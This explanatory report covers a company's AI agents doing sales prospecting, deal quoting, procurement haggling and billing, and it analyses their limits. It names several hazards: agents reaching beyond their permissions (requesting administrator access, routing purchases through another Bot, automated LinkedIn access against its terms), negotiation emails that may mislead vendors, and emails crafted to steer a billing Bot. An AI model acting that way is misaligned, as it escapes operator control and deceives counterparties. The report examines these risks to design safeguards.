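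Letz relies most on a "chief of staff" Bot, with specialist Bots under it for prospecting, slides, forecasts and technical questions. Signals' *Don't chat with Grok Bot. Build a GTM team* (2026), a marketing site's account of a workshop she gave in August, describes the same arrangement. It advises against adding a Bot for every subtask because each handover has a downside.

According to GTMnow, the company's sales staff took to Grok Bot because it could operate tools through the screen when they had no reliable programmatic access. Its example, Salesforce, is an odd choice because SpaceXSI lists a connector for it. A simpler explanation is that selling involves a lot of copying between applications. Letz connects her Bots to at least ten applications, including Salesforce, Gmail, Slack, Notion, LinkedIn and the call-recording tools Granola and Gong.

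### Finding people to contact

Letz's team has a weekly "PG Friday" for pipeline generation (finding potential deals), when she gives her prospecting Bot a list of companies in the evening and reads the results the next morning. Overnight, the Bot gathers intent data (signs that a company may be about to buy), reads blog posts, scans LinkedIn and X, watches webinars and listens to podcasts. It then drafts emails that open by mentioning something the recipient has said or done and address the company's priorities.

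Letz saved this process as a skill. According to Signals, she enters five accounts and five prospects, and the Bot returns Gmail drafts and a spreadsheet with more information about each person. In the workshop, she told the Bot to make sure the contacts were in Salesforce before it drafted anything. This order is sensible because the Salesforce record may show that a colleague is already talking to the same person. She could load the messages into software that sends them on a schedule, but she prefers drafts she can read first.

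One of her hooks came from an 84-minute episode of Lenny's Podcast, which the Bot summarised from a link. Another method was to scan job advertisements for mentions of AI, Cursor or its competitors. Signals reports that this worked better than the company's internal tool for intent data. It gives no figures, but the idea is plausible, since an employer that wants programmers with experience of a rival product probably uses that product.

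In a larger version of the exercise in Cursor's documentation, the Bot researches 25 accounts from a CRM view and scores them on recent signs of intent to buy and fit with the company's ideal customer. It finds up to three relevant contacts at each account and drafts emails and LinkedIn messages in the style of attached examples. It skips anyone in an active sequence, a series of sales messages that software sends over days or weeks. The Bot returns a list for review and is not allowed to send anything or enrol anyone in a sequence. Cursor suggests running the research every night once the results are reliable, with the Bot still stopping at the review list.

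The length of that list makes it hard to review. Two messages to each of three contacts at 25 accounts makes 150 drafts. At two minutes per draft, a salesperson would need five hours to review one night's work. They would probably start skimming, and an approval step doesn't protect anyone if the approver has stopped reading. Letz's batches of five are much closer to what a person can check before the first call of the day.

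Some Bots monitor prospecting as well as doing it. *PG Bot*, a template by Scott that anyone can add to Grok Bot, produces a report on a named salesperson's territory. The report covers outreach, meetings and how many people the salesperson knows at each account. It also lists promising contacts whom nobody has approached and accounts that have been quiet for 30 days. The Bot asks for confirmation before it uses Slack or email. Such a report can expose neglect, but a manager who watches the outreach count too closely will get more outreach regardless of its quality.

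### Mass outreach and LinkedIn's rules

A personal message is persuasive partly because it takes effort. If a sales email mentioned a remark made 40 minutes into a podcast, the recipient could once assume that the sender had listened to it, but now a Bot may have found the remark. If several vendors have Bots do the same research overnight, an executive could receive multiple emails praising the same remark.

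Letz has Bots study her sent mail and build a profile of her style, and she gives them examples of outreach she is proud of. When she dislikes something in a draft, she has the Bot add the correction to a skill, such as her "anti-slop" skill. She has also banned em dashes. These steps should improve the drafts but also make them harder to recognise as automated, which helps the sender more than the recipient.

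Limits on volume deal with the problem more directly. Cursor's rule about active sequences prevents two campaigns from reaching the same person at once, and a small batch gives the salesperson time to discard weak drafts. The salesperson also needs to check that the hook is accurate, because congratulating someone on a remark they never made is worse than sending a generic email.

LinkedIn's user agreement has long prohibited members from using bots or other unauthorised automated methods to access the site or send messages, and LinkedIn can restrict the accounts of members who do. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so SpaceXSI cannot grant its customers an exception.

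Having a salesperson approve every message does not solve this, because the prohibition covers access as well as sending. A Bot that signs in with the salesperson's account and reads profiles all night may break the rules without contacting anybody, and the salesperson could lose an account that holds years of contacts. Letz includes LinkedIn in her list of tools to connect. Cursor's exercise is safer here because it connects only the CRM, intent sources and email. A Bot can use those to draft a LinkedIn message without opening LinkedIn, and the salesperson can then paste the message into LinkedIn.

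Cursor tells recruiters to have their Bot respect candidates' privacy and "each source's terms". Its sales example also asks for LinkedIn messages but doesn't include this instruction, so a sales team should add it.

### One Bot for each important account

Once a company is a serious prospect or a customer, the research shifts from finding people to keeping up with the account. Letz has one Bot for each of her strategic accounts. It follows the relevant Slack channels, summarizes calls and emails, and reports on support tickets. It flags requests for new features and looks for new features that the customer might want. In the workshop, she asked one of these Bots for a detailed summary of an account and any questions in its Slack channel. A separate Bot analyzes data and tracks usage across all her accounts.

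Separate Bots also have separate memories, which matters in sales, where mentioning one customer's plans to another could end both relationships.

Each account Bot also produces a weekly media rundown, and Letz has published the whole prompt for it. Before the first run, the Bot has to ask the salesperson which industry and product category they sell into, which topics count as signals, and which roles or teams at the account matter most. A salesperson following a freight company might answer that they sell programming tools to freight companies, care about AI and the replacement of old systems, and consider the head of engineering most important. The Bot saves the answers and uses them every week.

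It then searches the web for webinars, podcasts and recorded talks featuring people at the freight company, starting with those in the chosen roles. It also looks for interviews in which executives discuss strategy. On X, it searches for recent posts from or about the company and its known staff, prioritizing those that cover the saved topics or mention the salesperson's product category or competitors.

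The Bot compares what it finds with a state file, a running list of everything it has already covered. It has to go through each new item properly, which means getting the transcript or show notes, watching the video, or downloading the audio and transcribing it. If it finds a podcast with the head of engineering, it returns:

- three to six main points
- every mention of the product category or competitors, and whether the mention was favourable
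- notable quotes with timestamps
- one line on why the podcast matters for the account

For a post on X, the Bot gives the author, date, text, link and relevance. If a company's head of engineering mentions 31 minutes into a podcast that the company will choose a new coding tool in the spring, the Bot flags this as a buying signal.

The salesperson receives a single roundup, and the Bot updates the state file. A week later, the podcast may still be near the top of the search results, but the Bot leaves it out because it is already in the file. If there is nothing else to report, the Bot sends one line saying so, because silence could also mean that the routine had failed. When the Bot can't get a transcript, it has to work from the show notes and tell the salesperson this, so that they know not to rely on the details.

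The prompt is good, but anyone copying it should make a few changes. It should have a cut-off date, because the state file is empty on the first run and every old webinar counts as new. According to Signals, Letz made clear in the workshop that she did not want an article from 2015. The file should also identify items by title and speaker, since the same podcast often appears on several sites under different links. The prompt should request links for podcasts and talks as well as posts on X, so that the salesperson can hear what the head of engineering said before quoting it in an email.

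### Before, during and after a call

Letz's chief of staff Bot briefs her each morning on the day's meetings. It draws on Salesforce, Gmail, Slack and notes from earlier calls, or researches the company online if the meeting is with someone new. She asks for a briefing short enough to read on her phone on the way to work. The Bot can also have the slides Bot make a customised deck for each call.

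The slides Bot keeps a master deck in Figma, a design application, and copies it for each customer. Letz's favourite use is during a call, when she stops the Granola recording five or ten minutes before the end and tells the Bot to build a slide from the transcript. In the workshop, the Bot asked which deck to use and then added a block headed "What we've heard from you", with a screenshot and a link to the deck.

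If the Bot misunderstands the customer, the customer can see the mistake on screen and is the person best able to correct it. That makes this one of the safer uses of a Bot in a live conversation, although Letz still has to read the slide while running the meeting. SpaceXAI promised slides that showed the next steps before the call ended, but people often agree on next steps in the closing minutes, after Letz has stopped recording, a drawback SpaceXAI's announcement doesn't mention.

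The slides Bot also translates. Signals was impressed that it returned an 80-slide deck in another language, and Letz's example in the workshop was Japanese. This shows that the Bot finished the job, but a salesperson who doesn't read Japanese still needs a colleague who does to check the translation before the deck goes to a customer.

Letz uses a Bot connected to the company's codebase to answer technical questions. She calls it her "10x engineer". When a customer on a call asks something about the product that she doesn't know, she asks the Bot and gets an answer worded for the customer. According to Signals, she no longer needs to message an engineer or bring one to the call.

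She uses this Bot for the questions whose answers she is least able to check. Code is a good source for how a product behaves, but it may contain features that the company hasn't released or has switched off for some customers. It also doesn't show what the company is willing to promise in a contract. If a salesperson wrongly tells a customer that the product can keep all data in Europe, and the customer buys it for that reason, correcting the mistake later will be expensive.

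SpaceXSI was more careful in its own customer support. After an early stage limited to internal notes, it added traces and evaluations to every run. A trace records the steps a Bot took, so staff could find where an answer went wrong. On sales calls, a person relays the Bot's answer to the customer, but under time pressure. A salesperson could use the Bot for simple set-up questions and promise a written reply on security, data or anything else the customer might rely on. An engineer could then check the Bot's draft of that reply, which would still take less time than writing one.

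Letz suggests that people without access to the code connect the Bot to an internal knowledge tool such as Glean. If the documents there are current, they may be a better source than the code for many sales questions, because they were written to explain the product.

After the call, Bots draft the follow-up email from the Granola or Gong notes. A separate Bot watches Letz's recorded calls and points out what she could improve. Another prepares her weekly meeting with her manager and takes on tasks that come out of it.

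Signals reports that Letz also had a Bot checking her inbox every 15 to 30 minutes, but cut this to twice a day because the messages were distracting and the checks cost money. She told the Bot not to message her if nothing was waiting.

### Notes and forecasts in Salesforce

Sales managers forecast revenue by judging which open deals will close, when and for how much. In Salesforce, each potential deal has a record called an opportunity. The forecast depends on salespeople keeping these records current, and many don't. Letz counts forecasting among her least favourite manual tasks.

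Letz's forecasting Bot collects information from Granola, Gong, Slack and email and writes notes in her chosen format. The sources differ on what happens next. In SpaceXSI's guide, Letz writes that the Bot "auto updates" the opportunity notes. In Signals' account of the workshop, the Bot drafts the next steps, and Letz edits them before pushing them to Salesforce. GTMnow quoted the "auto updates" wording two weeks after the workshop, so a change in her practice doesn't by itself explain the difference. She may do both, or "auto updates" may be shorthand for a process that includes her edits. A company copying her setup has to decide whether to include the review, because following the guide alone would mean skipping it.

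The choice matters because small changes in wording can change a forecast. Suppose a customer says, "We'd like to start in January if the budget comes through." If a Bot shortens this to "Customer plans to start in January," the manager counts a deal that still depends on the customer's budget.

Letting the Bot write anyway can be reasonable if the salesperson would otherwise leave the record blank for three weeks, since an imperfect note from yesterday's call is probably better than nothing. Letz describes automatic updates only to notes, which are easier to correct than a changed amount or closing date. A company could let the Bot add dated notes with links to the call, but allow only people to change figures that go into the forecast.

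The company's own examples differ on this: Cursor's account-health task forbids CRM edits, whereas SpaceXAI's launch post presented them as finished work.

### From quote to signature

By October, SpaceXSI's sales team had moved part of this work to Team Bots. Wang and colleagues describe three, each for a different part of a deal.

Account Intel Bot helps salespeople in the early stages of a sale to identify prospects and prepare for customer conversations, which they still hold themselves. It also keeps Salesforce up to date. Letz divides the same work among several personal Bots, so Account Intel Bot probably reads much the same sources: the CRM, email, call notes and the public web.

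When a customer wants a price, Quote Bot generates a pricing proposal and prepares an order form using CPQ ("configure, price, quote") software. A salesperson using the software selects the products, quantities and length of contract. The software checks that the combination is allowed, applies the price list and any discount, and produces the quote. It usually requires a manager's approval for discounts above a set limit. The customer signs the order form, which states what they are buying and on what terms.

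Using CPQ software is a good design because the Bot doesn't have to calculate prices itself. Suppose a customer wants 300 seats at $50 a month for a year, with a 10% discount. The software will correctly calculate the full price of $180,000 and the discounted price of $162,000 every time. However, it can't detect whether the Bot entered the right request. If the customer asked for 350 seats on the call and the Bot entered 300, the software will still produce a valid quote for 300. The salesperson therefore needs to compare the inputs with what the customer asked for, but can mostly skip checking the arithmetic.

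The danger is greater in businesses that have no price list. In *Drafting Sales Proposals With AI?*, Zagorščak (2026) warns agencies that AI can quickly produce proposals with perfectly formatted estimates that are completely wrong. Zagorščak argues that skipping technical discovery, in which people investigate what a project requires before pricing it, costs far more than it saves. This applies fully to companies that build custom software, where the price mostly reflects a judgement about the amount of work. It applies less to subscriptions like the ones SpaceXSI sells, although a polished layout can make any quote look as though somebody has checked it.

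Many large customers ask for changes to the standard contract, such as 90 days to pay instead of 30 or the right to cancel early. Companies often send these requests to a deal desk, a team that decides which exceptions to accept and brings in finance or legal staff when needed. A separate team is useful because salespeople earn commission when a deal closes, which gives them a reason to agree to terms that are bad for the company.

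SpaceXSI's Deal Bot helps the company's deal desk review non-standard terms and approve deals. This requires comparing the customer's proposed terms with the standard ones, and presumably with the company's rules on exceptions. Wang and colleagues describe the Bot as assisting the team, while people make the decisions that need judgement. One such decision is whether to agree to let a very large customer cancel early, which depends on how much the company wants the deal.

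For a deal desk, the biggest risk is that Deal Bot fails to flag an unusual term. Marking a harmless clause as unusual wastes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but if the Bot misses a clause that gives the customer unlimited refunds, and the reviewer reads only the Bot's summary, the company may not notice until the customer asks for the money. The deal desk could reduce this risk by testing the Bot on old contracts whose unusual terms are already known, and by still reading the largest contracts in full.

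Vendavo (2026), which sells pricing and quoting software, also automates this stage. It launched an AI deal desk assistant a week before SpaceXSI described its Bots. Vendavo put its assistant inside the quoting software, whereas Quote Bot is a general-purpose agent that uses such software from outside. A built-in assistant should be easier to restrict to pricing tasks, but an agent like Quote Bot could also consult the emails and call notes where the customer explained what they wanted, if the company gives it access.

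After the customer signs, the contract goes to the accounting department. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes a Billing Bot that verifies the contract details before it generates an invoice. This check gives the company another chance to find a mistake in the order form.

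## How did a Bot find savings in company spending?

SpaceXAI also used a Bot for procurement, which means buying goods and services for a company, including negotiating and renewing contracts. Staff named it Haggle Bot. It monitored vendor spending, usage and renewals and looked for places to cut costs. It was the only example for finance departments in SpaceXAI's September announcement. The company published the details a day later, on 4 September, in *Setting Grok Bot loose on procurement*.

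Most of the Bot's targets were SaaS ("software as a service") subscriptions, which a company uses over the internet and often pays for by the seat. This spending tends to grow without anyone deciding to increase it. For example, an employee may change teams while the company keeps paying for the old seat, or a contract may renew before anyone checks how much the company still uses the product.

Procurement software helps companies approve new vendors and manage contracts, but SpaceXSI says it leaves open who is responsible for a product, why its costs have jumped, and why the company pays for two tools that do the same thing. These questions aren't difficult, but a fast-growing company rarely wants to spend an employee's afternoon answering them, so they are a sensible job for an agent.

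### What Haggle Bot could see

The company connected Haggle Bot to six systems. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, shows what the company pays each vendor. Notion and Google Drive hold documents, Gmail and Slack hold messages, and Hex is a tool for analysing data. The Bot used these systems to build a working map of about 125 active vendors.

Haggle Bot keeps a file on each vendor with the amount spent, the contract terms, the renewal date, the employee responsible and any quotes it has gathered. It also records the decisions of its operator, the person who supervises it. If the operator rejects a suggestion, the Bot has to note the reason and avoid making the same kind of suggestion again.

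Combining the systems is useful because each holds only part of the information. Payment records can show that the company pays for 200 seats, but the Bot needs login records to see how many people use them. Even if 50 people have stopped logging in, they may need the product again for a project in March, and the Bot has to find the right conversation in Slack or ask someone to learn that.

### What it could do, and what it couldn't

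The company published Haggle Bot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. Other companies can fill in their own systems, people and limits. The suggested permissions fall into three groups:

- Haggle Bot may read spending data, message colleagues, request administrator access, pull reports and update its vendor files without asking.
- It needs the operator's explicit consent every time it sends something to a vendor.
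- It must never sign, buy, subscribe, approve a charge or make any other binding commitment.

These limits are sensible, with one exception. A Bot that can request administrator access without asking its operator may end up with more access than the operator intended, because a busy colleague might simply grant it. A company copying the prompt could move such requests into the group that needs consent.

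The company says Haggle Bot needed explicit approval to spend money or accept terms, whereas the prompt's suggested limits ban both outright. A ban is safer because the operator can't approve a purchase by mistake while working through a list of drafts.

*Haggle Bot*, Gartshein's public template that other customers can import, is stricter about messages. The Bot needs the operator's consent for each one, even a Slack message to a colleague. This prevents it from pestering the whole company, but it also removes some of the benefit. If the Bot has to ask four people to find out who uses a product, the operator has to approve four messages.

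### What counted as a good finding

A Bot with access to spending records could easily list the largest vendors and recommend renegotiating with all of them. The prompt gives "Renegotiate our CRM (~$50k)" as an example of a weak finding, since it doesn't explain why the vendor would agree or where the $50,000 comes from.

In the example of a strong finding, the company pays for 210 seats on a video tool that renews on 14 October, and the administrator's logs show that 74 have been idle for 90 days. The Bot recommends renewing only 150 seats, which would save about $18,000 a year, and the employee responsible for the tool has confirmed this. That works out to about $300 per seat a year. Since 136 people use the tool, 150 seats would leave 14 spare.

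A finding counts as a real opportunity only if it has a dollar amount traced to current spending data, a specific way to save the money, and a reason to act now, such as an approaching renewal. If any of these is missing, Haggle Bot has to label the finding a lead, name the missing data and look for it. For each finding, it presents what the company pays today, the realistic saving, a single recommendation and the steps it has already taken, in that order.

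The template also has a good way of avoiding unnecessary recommendations. Its vendor database has a column for marking whether the company should switch products, renegotiate, cut waste or stay put, and Gartshein tells the Bot to leave it blank for most vendors. If the Bot had to fill in every row, it would find something to recommend for all 125 vendors, and someone would have to read all those recommendations.

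### Unused seats and subscriptions

The company began with an audit of its SaaS spending. Haggle Bot asked the IT team which employees had seats in one product and when each had last used it, then compared the answers with the bill. It found that 43 paid seats had gone unused for 90 days and listed the holders' names so staff could review and downgrade the seats. SpaceXSI puts the saving at $14,220, or about $331 per seat.

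It doesn't give a period for that figure. If it is annual, each seat cost a little under $28 a month, an ordinary price for office software. It also doesn't report how many of the 43 seats the company gave up after the review. Some may have belonged to people on parental leave or people who need the product only for an annual task, so the company would still need to ask about the people on the list before deciding which seats to remove.

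Haggle Bot also found that the company was spending $85,662 a year on unused SKUs (stock-keeping units) in another product. SKUs are items that a vendor prices separately, such as an extra software feature or additional storage. The company paid for this product monthly, so the cuts immediately lowered its spending by about $7,139 a month. Under an annual contract, it might have had to keep paying until the renewal date.

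Idle seats are easy to spot in usage data, but finding the person who can decide what to do about them often takes longer. Haggle Bot seems to have been good at finding that person. In one audit, it needed to know who managed the relationship with a vendor and what the company planned to do with the product. It messaged the owners listed in Ramp and followed their referrals until it reached engineers who knew enough to decide. When an answer was incomplete, it worked out what was missing and asked for it.

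Employees tend to abandon this tedious work after the second unanswered message. The Bot's questions still take up colleagues' time, and they may resent being questioned by a Bot about a $30 subscription. Gartshein tells the Bot to include the vendor, the renewal date, the current cost and the reason the number matters, so that the recipient can answer without already knowing about the renewal.

### Negotiating a renewal

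Saving money on a renewal often requires the vendor to agree to a lower price, whereas cutting unused seats does not. When one SaaS contract came up for renewal, staff asked Haggle Bot to review the quote and look for alternatives. The Bot compared the vendor's offer with the company's current annualized spending and recommended against the options that added seats current usage didn't justify.

Haggle Bot then compared the quote with prices for Zoom, Webex and webinar platforms. The prompt requires at least three real alternatives, each priced for the products and quantities on the company's latest invoice. The Bot has to date and cite every price and distinguish the published price from what buyers pay. It also has to include the cost of moving everyone to a new system, because leaving that out could make a competitor look 30% cheaper.

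Haggle Bot has to show the operator a plan before it drafts an email to a vendor. The plan covers the target price, the opening bid, the point at which the company would walk away, and what it could offer in exchange for a discount. It also includes the Bot's next two moves if the vendor refuses, makes a counter-offer or doesn't reply.

The suggested opening bid is 5–10% below the company's target but never more than 25% below the vendor's latest quote. If the vendor quotes $100,000 and the company hopes to pay $85,000, the Bot would open between $76,500 and $80,750. If the target were $80,000, a bid 10% lower would be $72,000, but the 25% limit would raise it to $75,000. The limit keeps the Bot from bidding so low that the vendor stops taking it seriously.

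Haggle Bot asks for a lower unit price on the largest negotiable item. It doesn't bargain over items where the company can save money on its own by ordering fewer. Its emails give one reason for each request and propose a price for every item, because the vendor will otherwise set the missing prices. The tone has to be warm because the vendor's salesperson will need to argue for the discount internally.

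The prompt also suggests hiding usage data, seat counts, internal projects, any urgency, and the decision to renew from the vendor. Withholding this information is normal in negotiation, but one of the prompt's suggested reasons for a discount is a competitive process. If the company has already decided to stay, telling the vendor that it is choosing between competitors would be misleading. The Bot's research into alternatives would make the claim more convincing but not true, so the operator needs to check the reason as well as the price.

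Gartshein requires emails to go out under the operator's name with "no agent fingerprint", so the vendor may not realise that an AI system wrote the message. This matters less when the operator has read and approved every word, since people have long signed letters that others drafted.

In this renewal, staff set the minimum quantities they wanted to keep, edited the Bot's draft and approved the email. Haggle Bot made an opening bid below the highest price the company was willing to pay. SpaceXSI doesn't report the vendor's answer, the final price or any saving, so the case shows that a Bot can prepare for a negotiation but not that it got a better deal.

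### The weekly supplies order

Haggle Bot also worked on a much more ordinary purchase, the technology, snacks and hygiene supplies that the company's office team orders every Friday for the next group of new employees. The team already had another Bot, Amazon Bot, to place the order through the corporate Amazon account. Amazon Bot reads the number of new hires from Slack and works in applications including Gmail, Ramp, Google Sheets and the staff records system Rippling.

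An automated order can repeat the same mistake every week. A Bot that orders a keyboard for each new hire will keep buying them even if the office has 30 unopened ones. The company therefore had Haggle Bot reconsider the order before Amazon Bot placed it.

Haggle Bot can see how quickly the office uses its supplies, the seat map of each building, and the quotes and shopping carts from the last four orders. It uses this information to prepare a Google Sheet of the quantities for each new employee's kit. If two people postpone their start dates, the office staff can change the number of arrivals in the sheet.

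The Bot then checks prices at Amazon, Costco, Walmart and Uline, a supplier of packaging and workplace goods. If none of them sells the product for less, the Bot can consider another brand's equivalent. It puts the comparisons in a sheet for staff to review, which is important because two headsets, for example, can have the same listed features but very different microphones.

Next, Haggle Bot drafts an email to the company's Amazon representative. The email cites competitors' prices from the same day and asks for lower prices on particular items through Amazon's discount programme for businesses. Once the prices are settled, Haggle Bot passes the order back to Amazon Bot, which places it. In one run, the process cut the price of a technology order by 58%, from $14,629 to $6,143.

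That is a large reduction to get from haggling alone. The process could have lowered the bill by ordering fewer items, choosing cheaper brands or getting better prices, but SpaceXSI doesn't say how much each contributed. If most of the reduction came from ordering fewer items, the original order may have been too large, and a person might have found much of the same saving by checking the supply cupboard.

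The handoff between the two Bots also creates a gap in the rules. Haggle Bot must never buy anything, but it can send an order to a Bot that does, so the ban prevents very little unless a person approves the purchase at that point. Gartshein partly closes this gap in the template by requiring the operator's consent for drafts sent to another agent. A company using both Bots could also have Amazon Bot ask for approval before it pays, which would protect against bad orders from any source.

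### Adding up the savings

The two software findings come to $99,882. The reduction in the technology order brings the total to $108,368.

| Finding | Amount | Does it recur? | Did the company realise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 idle seats | $14,220 | Probably, if the company gave them up | Not shown |
| Unused items in a monthly subscription | $85,662 a year | Yes, unless the company buys them again | Yes, by its own account |
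| One technology order | $8,486 | No | Probably, though it published no receipt |

The $85,662 total covers a full year of savings, most of which the company had not yet made by 4 September. Grok Bot had been a working internal tool for only about six weeks, so the cuts could have lowered at most two monthly bills, saving no more than about $14,277. The rest depends on the company not buying the same items again over the following year.

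The $8,486 excess comes from a single order. The office team orders every Friday, but multiplying that figure by 52 to get more than $441,000 a year would assume the same excess in every order. Once the office has corrected its quantities and found cheaper suppliers, the lower price becomes normal.

About 79% of the $108,368 came from unused items in one forgotten subscription, so the total is a poor guide to what another company should expect to find. Without those items, the list would have totaled $22,706.

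SpaceXSI reports "more than $100,000 in direct savings" without showing how it reached that figure. The figure may not be the sum of the three findings, since Haggle Bot also worked on larger renewals for which the company gives no amounts. A day earlier, SpaceXAI had put the savings at "tens of thousands of dollars". The software findings alone fit that description, at just under $100,000, and adding the order takes the total past $100,000. The earlier figure might therefore have left out the order, but the announcement might also have used an older figure, or there might have been a new finding overnight.

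By October, a stronger version of the claim was circulating on X. According to *马斯克要让AI帮企业“砍价”* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, a user claimed that Haggle Bot had saved a team more than $100,000 in its first week. If this referred to the company's own case, the claim had changed from savings "identified" over an unspecified short period to money saved in a week.

Musk replied to that user that his team was putting a lot of resources into a dedicated "Hagglebot" for businesses. He expected it to improve companies' cost efficiency by 5% or more, which he said could be worth up to $6 trillion a year across the world economy. That estimate is hard to take seriously because a lower price saves the buyer exactly as much as it costs the seller. If every company haggled 5% off its bills, most of the money would move between companies. IT之家 noted that Musk had not explained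 how the product would negotiate, which deals it could handle, when it would launch or what it would cost.

### What people still did, and what the Bot cost

Staff answered Haggle Bot's questions, checked its lists and approved its messages to vendors. SpaceXSI acknowledges that they also still revised its emails for tone and to give vendors the right amount of information. Some rules in the template appear to come from these corrections. Gartshein bars the Bot from citing quote numbers and from using a particular line about having gone through a quote with finance. The Bot must also avoid bare commands when writing to long-standing partners.

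The company hasn't published how many hours this work took. For the easiest findings, the time probably doesn't matter much. At $100 an hour, a saving of $14,220 would pay for 142 hours of staff time, far more than anyone should need to review 43 names. The time matters more for the supplies order, which is placed every week. If the office team spends two hours on Friday checking substitute products to save $150, the company loses money at that rate.

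Haggle Bot's running cost is also unreported. Cursor charges for Bots by the amount of work they do, and searching four shops for every item on a list takes many steps. SpaceXSI can evidently estimate such costs, because it reported later that month that Grok Bot could resolve customer-support tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30 each. It gave no comparable figure for a vendor review or a supplies order.

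A customer that measures its own bill still can't be sure the price will last. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, reported that a user had complained to Musk about running out of allowance four days early. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". If SpaceXSI responds by raising prices or reducing allowances, using a Bot to check vendors' prices every week will become more expensive. Using it to review each vendor once a year, a few months before renewal, would add much less to the bill.

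### Would an ordinary audit have found the same savings?

Unused software licences are common, and companies don't need an agent to find them. Zylo (2026), which sells software for managing SaaS subscriptions, found that organisations leave an average of 36% of their licences unused, measured against recommended levels of use. Zylo has an interest in a high number, but Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for SaaS Management Platforms* (2026) gives a similar one, with up to 30% of licences unused or underused. The Gartner report compares products that already track and reduce this spending.

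An IT employee could have found the 43 idle seats by sorting a spreadsheet by date of last use, and the IT team supplied the data that Haggle Bot used. SpaceXSI doesn't report the total number of seats in that product, so readers can't tell whether the company had an unusual amount of waste. It also doesn't report its total spending on vendors, which readers would need to judge whether $108,368 was a large saving for the company.

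Savings may also have been unusually easy to find at SpaceXAI because it had just absorbed the fast-growing Cursor. A company with an established procurement team would probably have cut the obvious waste already.

Haggle Bot was arguably more useful for following up on idle seats than for identifying them, which a spreadsheet can do. It found the people responsible, priced alternatives and drafted the emails. Other companies also sell agents for this work. The Information reported that Cribl, a data-management startup, had spent a year using an agent from the procurement software company Zip to read its contracts, identify where it might be overpaying and draft requests for lower prices.

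A company could test whether Haggle Bot adds anything by first doing an ordinary audit and cancelling the seats that a login report shows are idle. It would then give the Bot the same vendors and count only the additional savings it finds. Six months later, the finance team could check the invoices to see whether the promised savings appeared, then subtract the Bot's usage charges and the cost of the time staff spent answering its questions.

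## What accounting work was given to Bots?

SpaceXAI gave five Team Bots the work of collecting payment after a customer signs a contract. They set up the customer's account, send the invoice, answer questions about it, record the payment and follow up with the customer if payment is late. Bains and colleagues described the arrangement on 16 November, more than ten weeks after the enterprise opening. Haggle Bot, the finance example SpaceXAI gave in September, dealt with spending instead.

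The post's summary says that each Bot owns its job "end to end" and involves people only when the work needs judgment. In the body, Bains and colleagues write more cautiously that the company is "starting to" assign these jobs, and that the Bots come to staff for judgment or approval. Approval is an important addition because a Bot may be able to issue a refund without help and still need someone's permission.

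| Bot | Job | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning Bot | Checks contracts and opens or closes customer accounts | Paul Bains |
| Billing Bot | Verifies contract details and generates invoices | Billing Lead |
| Billing Support Bot | Answers questions about bills | Billing Lead |
| Cash Applications Bot | Matches payments to invoices | Collections and Support Lead |
| Collections Bot | Pursues unpaid invoices | Collections and Support Lead |

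Putting software on an organisation chart may look like a joke, but it does establish who has to answer for a wrong invoice.

Using five Bots instead of one also seems reasonable. According to *The Ultimate Guide to Grok Bot* (Beliūnas, 2026), one good reason to add a Bot is that its work has to be judged differently, which is true of most of these jobs. For example, an invoice is right if it matches the contract, but a payment reminder is right only if the customer still owes the money. The need for a separate Billing Support Bot is the least clear, because it uses much the same records as Billing Bot. But it also reads messages from outsiders, which is a good reason not to give it the tools that create invoices.

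### One contract through all five Bots

Larkfield Freight is an invented customer. The checks in this example illustrate ordinary accounting practice and are not SpaceXSI's own rules.

Larkfield signs the order from the Quote Bot example for 300 seats for one year, at $162,000 after a 10% discount. The vendor's deal desk has agreed to let Larkfield pay quarterly, within 60 days of each invoice. The contract starts on 1 January 2027.

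The signed order form triggers Provisioning Bot. The Bot checks the signatures, the customer's legal name, the product, the number of seats and the start date, then opens an account with 300 seats. If the order form lists 300 seats but an attached schedule lists 350, the Bot should stop and ask, because choosing either number would mean guessing what the two companies agreed.

Provisioning Bot also closes accounts, and mistakes there are worse. Closing Larkfield's account by mistake would lock 300 people out of their work, whereas opening it a day late would annoy the customer.

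Billing Bot then compares the contract with the account and generates the first quarterly invoice, for $40,500, due on 2 March. If it missed the discount, it would bill Larkfield $45,000. If it missed the 60-day term, the due date would be wrong and Collections Bot would start pursuing Larkfield a month early. Billing Bot therefore needs to read the signed contract itself. If it relied on the details Provisioning Bot entered, it would repeat any mistake in them.

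Larkfield's accounts department replies that it can't pay an invoice without a purchase order number. Billing Support Bot finds the number on the order form and asks Billing Bot for a corrected invoice. A person or a Bot also has to cancel the original invoice, or Larkfield will appear to owe $81,000.

A week later, another email, apparently from the same person, says that Larkfield has overpaid and asks for a refund to a new bank account. Billing Support Bot should pass this to an employee, who can phone Larkfield on a number the company already had. Fraudsters send such emails to human accountants too, but emails to a Bot can also include text designed to steer the model. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security* says that its defences reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

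Cash application means matching a payment to the invoice it pays and recording the invoice as settled. On 26 February, $40,475 arrives from "LF Holdings" with no invoice number. The payer is Larkfield's parent company, and a bank has deducted a $25 fee. A rule that looks for the same name and amount would find no match. Cash Applications Bot could compare the date, the near-identical amount and the names in the contract, and then propose a match. The vendor might let it accept differences of up to $50 and send payments with larger differences to a person.

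A wrong match causes errors in two customers' records. Larkfield would still appear to owe $40,500, and another customer would appear to have paid. Collections Bot would then pursue Larkfield instead of the customer who still owed money.

Rokt, an e-commerce technology company, reports that its own system matches about 70% of payments automatically and saves more than four hours of manual work a day. High-confidence matches go straight into Rokt's accounting software, and staff review matches in a dashboard. These results give a reasonable idea of how much of the work might remain for people, though they aren't evidence about Grok Bot.

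By 10 June, Larkfield hasn't paid its second invoice, which was due on 31 May. Before writing to Larkfield, Collections Bot checks for unmatched payments that could be Larkfield's and for unanswered questions about the bill. If it finds neither, it sends a polite reminder and tells the account manager. Rokt found that its account managers and clients often had different ideas of what a client owed, so alerting the manager could prevent an awkward call.

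If Larkfield replies that the product hasn't worked since April, or asks for another three months to pay, Collections Bot should hand the case to a person, because either reply could lead to a change in the contract. A person should also decide whether to suspend the account, because Provisioning Bot could probably suspend it in seconds and the vendor might lose a customer worth $162,000 a year over one late payment.

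### Separate Bots can share the same authority

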